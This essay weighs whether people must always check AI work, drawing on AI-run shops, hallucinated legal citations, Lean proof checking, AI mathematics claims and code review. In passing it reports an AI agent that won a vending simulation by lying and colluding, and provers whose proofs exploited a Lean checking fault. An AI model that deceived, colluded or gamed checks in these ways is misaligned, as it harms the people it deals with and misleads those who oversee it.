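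Luna, the AI agent managing the shop, did not act until an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written its own rule on lateness, then lost track of it until people reminded it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

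### From "still" to "always"

The Indian newspaper Sakshi concluded from the dismissal that people will be needed however far AI advances, as the headline of its article says (*అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!*). The article quotes Andon Labs as saying that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. The episode is therefore good evidence that a leading model of August 2026 needed supervision in this job, but it can't show what a later model will need.

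Lists of failures have the same limitation, because each entry describes one model with one set of tools on one date. Failures drop off these lists as developers fix them, as happened with the original car wash question and most of the office shop's losses. The lists stay long because people keep looking for new failures and publish the striking ones, so a list's length doesn't measure how often models fail or whether they are improving.

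A better argument for "always" would be that new failures keep replacing old ones. Models still got the tyre question wrong after they had learned the car wash question. Andon Labs also runs a simulated vending business, where Claude Opus 5 achieved the best result yet in July 2026 by lying and colluding, according to a TechCrunch report that LampLighter (2026) reposted as *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*. Earlier models had lost money by being too generous, so a reviewer who had learned to look for unwise discounts would have been looking for the wrong fault.

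This pattern is a good reason to expect mistakes from the next few models and to keep checking them. But it covers only a few years of one kind of system, and it doesn't show that new mistakes will always appear or that only people could catch them. Luna's leniency points to a need for human judgment that better models would not remove. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, welcomes the agent's kindness to its staff but says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. How much profit the shop should give up for kindness depends on what its owners want. A more accurate model could forecast the cost of each choice, but the forecast wouldn't settle which one they should make.

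## Invented citations in court filings

The office shop's nonexistent Venmo account was a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Court filings are an unusually good public record of these errors because opposing lawyers have a reason to look for them and judges publish their findings.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to legal databases, so they used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such rulings, records that the lawyers stood by the citations when the court questioned them and filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Judge Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them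 and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion.

### A brief that went through three rounds of AI review

In February 2026 Judge Failla of the same New York court ruled on a more extreme case, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued several companies and individuals for trademark infringement and unfair competition. On 20 June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, one of the defendants, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims.

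Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of errors. At least 13 of the cases in the brief did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them. Feldman replied that he had given up an expensive research subscription and could not verify some citations, and he asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and reported the errors to the court on 26 June.

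Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his florid reply, he compared his duties to those of ancient scribes and included a quotation supposedly from the *Mata* ruling. The ruling doesn't contain those words. The court searched Google and found that they came from a law firm's article about the case.

In August, Feldman submitted another brief citing Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC, 908 F.3d 49. The numbers refer to page 49 of volume 908 in a series of federal appeal decisions. MacMull reported that no such case existed, and the court found that the page belongs to an unrelated criminal appeal. Feldman responded with a Google Scholar screenshot of a real case with nearly the same name, but that case concerned credit reporting and never mentioned the New York law he was discussing. He had meant to cite a different Himmelstein case, which he had cited in an earlier letter to the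 court.

The court eventually found that 14 of the 60 cases in the first brief were invented, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Feldman said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but had never checked the citations himself. Because of his conduct, Failla struck the papers of his client, Affable, from the record and entered a default judgment against it. In October 2026 she also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the errors.

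People found all these errors, but finding most of them took no legal skill. A program could have looked up the case names and searched the real decisions for the quoted words. But the credit-reporting case was real, so somebody had to see that it was irrelevant.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin counts a case if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on hallucinated material. He also counts some decisions in which a party's use of AI remained unconfirmed.

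Many entries don't involve a punishment. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company with an interest in selling verification tools, analysed the American entries in October and counted 885 cases involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. It found a recorded professional sanction, such as a suspension, in only 116 of the lawyers' cases.

The database misses errors that somebody corrected before filing, that nobody noticed, or that a judge did not mention. It also covers the United States better than most countries because American court records are easier to obtain. Above all, nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so the count cannot be turned into an error rate.

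The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear if he finds more decisions from recent months. Rulings also lag behind the filings they discuss, by more than seven months in Feldman's case, so the database is slow to show how current models perform.

### Why models invent facts

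Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain the problem statistically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Their main result links producing valid statements to recognising them. Suppose that a test consists half of valid statements from the training text and half of plausible errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities can serve as a classifier by accepting any statement with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

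error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate on the left is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is small for something like a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text. Pre-training tends to make δ small because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text. If |V|/|E| and δ are both negligible, a model that misclassifies 10% of the test must produce errors at least 20% of the time.

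The proof covers two kinds of classifier mistake. When the classifier accepts an error, the model has given that error enough probability to produce it sometimes. When the classifier rejects valid statements, the model still gives all the rejected statements together about the same probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones can hold only a little of this probability, so most of it goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because half of the test is valid statements and half is errors.

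Some facts are hard for a model to recognise because they follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

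The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appear. Alan Turing used the same idea to estimate the chance of seeing something new. If 200 of 1,000 observed birds are each the only one observed from its species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet seen.

Legal citations have a simple format, and Charlotin told the news agency AFP that models can readily follow it and generate fakes (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). But the volume and page number are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from the names of the parties. A famous ruling appears in thousands of documents, but a model may have seen an obscure one only once or never.

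None of this makes hallucination permanent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid it by saying "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with them. Their theorem applies to base models that match the frequencies in their training text, and developers can change that behaviour later.

The mathematics is also more about whether output agrees with a body of text than whether it agrees with the world. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the theory defines a fact as a statement that the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a truth missing from Wikipedia, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, so models repeat some of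 them in addition to inventing facts as the theorem predicts.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should always guess. With a penalty of 1 point for errors, guessing earns

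0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4,

and abstaining is the better choice.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. Guessing then pays only above the threshold. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and for 90% it is 9. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The automatic scoring described earlier for the AIME question also gives a model that answers "I don't know" the same zero as one that makes up a wrong number.

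The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this varies between uses. Someone brainstorming café names might accept a confidence threshold near zero, while a lawyer should want a very high one. People have to choose the threshold, but they can do so once for a whole class of work instead of for every answer.

### Error rates with and without search

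A model that can search the web has less need to guess. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test by Swiss and German researchers. Each of its 950 conversations opens with a question about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or programming, and another model then asks two follow-up questions. The researchers check whether the cited sources exist and whether they support the model's claims.

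| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, all subjects | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, all subjects | about 60% | about 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research questions: errors in the reference | 38.6% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, research questions: claims the source doesn't support | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed about 82% of Claude's reference errors on the research questions and about 65% of its unsupported claims. With search, unsupported claims were still about four times as common as reference errors. These rates apply to these demanding conversations, not to chatbot use in general. Both companies have since released stronger models.

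Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested newer models on a narrower question: whether they invent references when writing short literature reviews. In a 2023 study, 55% of the works cited in such reviews by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other recent models still did. Queen and Zou classify the original finding as expired, meaning the trend across 20 models had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. They found that hallucinations in niche subjects had weakened but not disappeared. The literature-review test measures only whether a work exists, so a model could do well on it and still misdescribe what it cites.

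Commercial legal research tools look up documents before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, so access to legal documents did not by itself make the answers reliable. These rates can't be compared directly with those of the models in HalluHard because the questions and scoring were different.

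### Looking up whether a case exists

A program can check for invented cases without judging any legal argument. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes one from the Free Law Project, the American non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free archive of court records. The program compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the archive and flags those it can't find. The non-profit launched it in 2024, a year before Feldman filed his first brief.

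A failed search is a warning, but it does not prove that a case is fake. Failla accepted that unpublished decisions can be hard to find without a paid subscription, and a free archive may lack some of them. The program also has to check that the case name matches the citation, because a search for the volume and page alone would find a real page for Feldman's citation, 908 F.3d 49.

Someone must also decide which faults make a citation fake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a ruling in which the judge counted a citation as fabricated if nobody could find the case by name, or if the citation led somewhere else and had nothing to do with the lawyer's point. He excluded typing errors, wrong names and real cases whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, although he called this last fault "grossly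 misleading". A program could apply most of this rule once a person had written it.

Researchers have already checked citations automatically on a scale no group of readers could match. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. Screening by preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

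A separate audit in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, searched four databases for the titles of 97.1 million references. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The two totals are not comparable because the audits used different methods and covered different papers. The *Lancet* team found that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

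Many of these papers had passed peer review, but the automatic search found errors that reviewers had missed or never looked for. So the claim that people must always check is wrong for this kind of error. People still have to follow up doubtful results, but they don't need to look up every reference.

### Deciding whether a case supports the argument

A citation to a real case can still mislead. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 documented errors. Invented cases made up 53% of them, false quotations 20% and misdescriptions of real cases 26%. A program can look up a case and search a decision for a quotation, so existing techniques could in principle catch the first two kinds, which make up nearly three-quarters of the errors.

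That estimate is probably too favourable to the programs. The percentages describe errors that somebody noticed, and an invented case is easier to notice than a subtle misreading of a real one. In an Illinois case from 2025, the defence admitted to one invented case among the 58 it had cited. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the other side then found 14 places where a cited case did not support the point, some involving fabricated holdings and quotations. Other partners had reviewed the brief before the firm filed it, but the lead lawyer said he didn't consider reading the cases part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the lawyer who had used ChatGPT $10,000.

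Judging whether a cited case supports a claim is much harder for some citations than for others. A text search could have shown that Feldman's credit-reporting case never mentioned the law in question. Court records also largely show whether a later court has overturned a decision, and commercial services have tracked this for decades. Hicks says the Free Law Project is building a free AI version of these services and testing it against a set of cases that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped assemble.

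Other disputes can't be settled by looking up the answer. Competent lawyers can disagree about whether a ruling's reasoning extends to a new situation, and a judge then has to decide. Hicks also describes research on AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments. To find such mistakes, a reviewer has to know the client's aims as well as the law.

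The practical way to catch many misdescriptions is to open the case and read it. A language model could do some of that reading, but Feldman's brief still contained errors after three rounds of AI review. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original rulings.

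American courts also require lawyers to read the cases they cite, however they found them. Failla held that Feldman would have broken this rule even if his whole explanation had been true, because he cited cases he hadn't read. A perfect citation checker would remove one practical reason for the rule, but the lawyer who signs a brief would still be responsible for it unless the courts changed the rule.

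## Mathematical proofs checked by people and by computer

A program can check a mathematical argument itself, whereas a citation checker can confirm that a court case exists but not that a lawyer's argument follows from it. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Most AI companies use a proof checker called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

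### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, which describes what would count as a proof of the statement. A proof is an object of that type. For example, the proof of "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks that the function returns an object of the required type.

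People rarely write these objects by hand. They use tactics, small programs that each change what remains to be proved, and Lean assembles the object from the results. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the finished object, even if a tactic has a bug or a language model wrote the whole proof. MIT's lecture notes on Lean describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search". A model that often makes mistakes can therefore still produce reliable proofs, since it can make any number of attempts and the kernel rejects the ones that fail.

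The kernel is also software and could have bugs. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

The software around the kernel has had faults too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that could let a command report success when the kernel had not checked the proof. The developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had claimed at least three proofs that depended on this fault. A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to exploit any gap in it.

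*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberate attempts to cheat. For high-risk cases, it recommends stating the theorem in a separate trusted file. A program called comparator then builds the proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that theorem.

### AlphaProof's training

Lean checks proofs without a human judge, so developers can use it as a source of verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

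AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. It was trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A language model produced its practice material by translating roughly a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

For each statement, the network suggested tactics and estimated how many steps remained. A search followed the most promising suggestions, while Lean carried out each tactic and returned the new state of the proof. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, so a simple 12-step proof scored −12. The network then learned from the successful attempts.

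A mistranslated problem did little harm in training, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and even a false one was useful practice. Accurate translation matters much more when somebody wants the answer to a particular question. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each took two to three days of computing, far longer than contestants get. With another system's solution to the geometry problem, the total was 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

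### When a proved statement means something else

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. For example, 5 − 10 has no answer among the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), but Lean returns 0, and its documentation page *Natural numbers* proves 5 − 10 = 0 as a theorem. When Weng (2023) asked on the Lean forum why 0 − 1 = 0 came out true, another user explained that the alternative was tedious because people would have to prove, every time they subtracted, that the first number was large enough.

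Suppose a shopkeeper wants to prove that a pricing plan can't lose money, and enters the takings t and the costs c as natural numbers. The theorem is

t − c ≥ 0.

Lean accepts a proof of this for every t and c, because no natural number is below zero. If the takings are $300 and the costs are $500, Lean calculates a difference of 0, so the theorem holds even though the shop has lost $200. Entering t and c as integers, which include negative numbers, fixes the statement. Lean will then accept a proof only if the details of the plan guarantee that takings cover costs.

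Such mistakes are common even in the collections of problems researchers use to test AI systems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five of these collections and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 796 of them about subtraction. Many were duplicates or false alarms, but 398 came with machine-checked evidence of a fault.

The researchers also asked language models to compare Lean statements with the original problems. On a set of problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a person still had to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

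Provers can find mistranslations as well. *Maestro* (2026), a paper on a team of AI agents that writes Lean proofs, reports that the agents proved 22 test statements false. One came from a university competition problem about a function f, an infinite sum of powers of x in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. Given that f(2/3) = 3/2, the task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. Somebody had typed "f 1/2" instead of "f (1/2)", and Lean reads "f 1/2" as f(1) divided by 2. The condition forces infinitely many coefficients to be 1, so f(1) is an endless sum of ones. Lean gives such sums the value 0, so the task became to prove that half of 0 is irrational.

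A mistranslation that makes a statement too easy is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124, one of many left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, in a weaker form than Erdős had intended. Nobody had spotted the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks for a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, unless the theorem is already stated in Mathlib, whose maintainers have checked the wording. The work of checking a statement doesn't grow with the length of the proof, and people need to do it only once for each theorem.

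### The Erdős problems that were already solved

A correct proof of a correctly stated theorem may not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been "open for decades" and found partial results on 11 others. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems, objected right away. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

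Bloom knew what he had meant by a word on his own website, and he could see that the solutions came from existing papers. He didn't have to find a mistake in any proof. Lean would not have helped, because it accepts a valid proof no matter who found it first.

In this episode, people made a check that no proof checker could have made, but that is weak evidence that people must always make it. The false claim came from people at OpenAI, at least one of whom knew what GPT-5 had done. GPT-5 had also searched the literature better than the person who maintained the list. A program could make the same check by looking for earlier solutions before anyone announced a new one, provided it used the right definition of "open".

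### OpenAI's results in autumn 2026

Less than a year later, OpenAI made a much stronger claim. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The paper gave both a written proof and a Lean version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offers $1 million for settling the question.

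About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem. They found that a fluid that starts at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof relies on an outside force pushing the fluid, which the official problem allows. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the agents took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write and verify the Lean version.

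The Clay Institute said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it has not awarded the prize. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians.

On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The Lean check therefore gives good reason to believe the theorem but doesn't confirm the argument in the paper, which a mathematician would read to learn how the proof works.

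On the same day, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. These numbers don't give an error rate, since nobody could have checked all 722 papers in a day. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written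 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Lean catches mistakes such as sign errors. Without a Lean proof, someone has to read each argument closely, and the model can write papers faster than specialists can read them.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The company said its model had proved that the theory has a sound mathematical basis, which is the first half of another Clay prize problem. It asked five outside physicists to assess the proof before publication, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied.

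Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that physicists checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. By mid-November they had published the code but not the written proof.

### A proof that nobody has read in full

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the count of prime numbers stays as close as possible to a known estimate. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper.

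The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, on the basis of four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
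4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two of the proof checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Only the first of the four checks requires a judgement about meaning, and that judgement concerns a short statement that mathematicians had added to Mathlib before the proof existed.

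A person could not realistically have checked the rest. Alpöge says that his work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take over 500 days, and a page of research mathematics usually takes much longer than a minute. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

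This is strong evidence that AI can help produce mathematics beyond what people had managed alone. It doesn't test the ceiling claim directly, because Claude's training was not limited to human-generated data and a mathematician took part in the work.

On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down even without an outside force. The paper was short enough for people to read, but in late November nobody outside the team could fully check the result because the team had not yet released a file of numerical data needed for a key step.

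### Whether the result matters

Lean has no measure of whether a theorem is interesting. In August 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s. The agents finished in 11 days. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and checked one another's statements of them. A mistranslated statement could have wasted time, but it could not have made the final theorem false, because the kernel checks that the final theorem follows from what the agents actually proved. A person who wants to know whether the final theorem is true therefore needs to check only its one-line statement and the definitions it uses.

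Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a project to formalise the same theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that the result offers no insight into mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for ideas they can use elsewhere, and 13 million lines of code that confirm a known theorem may not contain any.

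Hubert and colleagues similarly leave open how an AI system could acquire mathematical taste or a sense of what is interesting. A model might learn to predict which results mathematicians will find useful. But if the aim is for people to understand mathematics, only they can say whether an explanation has worked for them.

### When the human answer was wrong

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test AI models. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the problems, and a program compares each model's answers with stored ones. In June 2026 Epoch published a correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Where a stored answer is wrong, the program marks a correct answer as incorrect, as Cunningham had warned, and does so every time a model gives that answer.

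Some errors of this kind are easy to find by calculation. A problem in ProverBench, one of the collections that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited, concerns whole-number solutions of

x² + y² − 1 = 4xy.

The problem gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. But then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The formula has x and u the wrong way round. Swapping them gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16. A program that tried the first few values of n would have caught the mistake.

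*Maestro*'s agents also found an error in published research. One of the 22 statements they disproved was already wrong in the paper it came from. Lean confirmed the disproof, and the maintainers of the test set later removed the statement.

### Why few fields have such a program

When a program can check every step of a proof, people don't have to, and they couldn't check one that is 17 million lines long. They still have to decide which theorem they want and make sure that the formal statement expresses it. Programs can help by finding counterexamples and suspicious subtractions, but whether the statement expresses the intended theorem depends on what the person meant.

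A computer can check a mathematical proof because mathematical objects have complete definitions, and everything a proof needs follows from those definitions and a few axioms. Nobody can define a patient, a contract dispute or a trip to the car wash so completely that the right decision follows by logic alone.

Formal proof can be useful outside mathematics. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post on the falling cost of Lean proofs, suggests proving that a set of security rules is consistent or that an automated contract limits the liability it creates. It adds that a proof about security rules depends on its assumptions. If a proof assumes that only staff have passwords and somebody steals one, the thief can get in even though every step of the proof is valid. Checking that assumption requires inspecting the building or its computers, which may or may not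 need a person.

The Navier–Stokes result has the same limit. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a breakdown in the equations would mean they had stopped describing the fluid completely. Lean can confirm what follows from the equations, but measurements are needed to show how well they describe water. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory before there was any proof because its predictions matched their experiments. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, calls OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work.

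## Code written faster than people can review it

Few programs have a specification as exact as a theorem in Lean. Automated tests can compare some of a program's results with the expected ones, but developers also read one another's code. Usually a developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague approves it or asks for corrections. The team then merges the approved change into the program and can later revert (undo) it if it causes trouble. AI tools have made writing these changes much faster, and reviewers have struggled to keep up.

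*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

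The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that staff did not meet such a target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after they adopted the tools. After accounting for company-wide effects in each month, they attribute a gain of about 46% to adopting AI and then using it more. The size of the effect is uncertain, since other methods put the average gain between about 14% and 42%, and the lowest estimates could be due to chance.

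The researchers treat their result as an upper bound on what most companies should expect, because the company they studied was keen on AI, put no limit on spending on the tools and had many new projects. The estimated gain was 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, and the 12% could be due to chance.

### What happened to review

The number of changes at the company roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

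| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that about 39 of every 100 changes before the mandate received a written comment from a reviewer and 11 received no human review. For every 100 changes before the mandate, there were about 310 in April 2026. About 65 of those 310 received a comment and 100 received no human review. The number of changes with comments therefore grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

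Despite this, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. After the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, they found that developers were no more likely to follow a merged AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

But these measures miss security holes, failures in use and code that will be hard to change later. Developers may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. And someone has to notice a fault before reverting a change, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, faster than changes overall, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones written by AI.

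Code review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no detectable use of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that when a person and an AI wrote a pull request together, developers usually closed it without any explicit review.

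Reviewers do still examine AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments than human ones. A study by He and colleagues found a similar difference of about 9% between changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month. Reviewers at the company in that study seem to have reviewed all code less closely, whoever wrote it.

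### From more code to more software

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, matching those who took up AI tools with similar ones who did not. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

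But the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works. On four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard formula with that elasticity, if the two inputs have equal weight, output is

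Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

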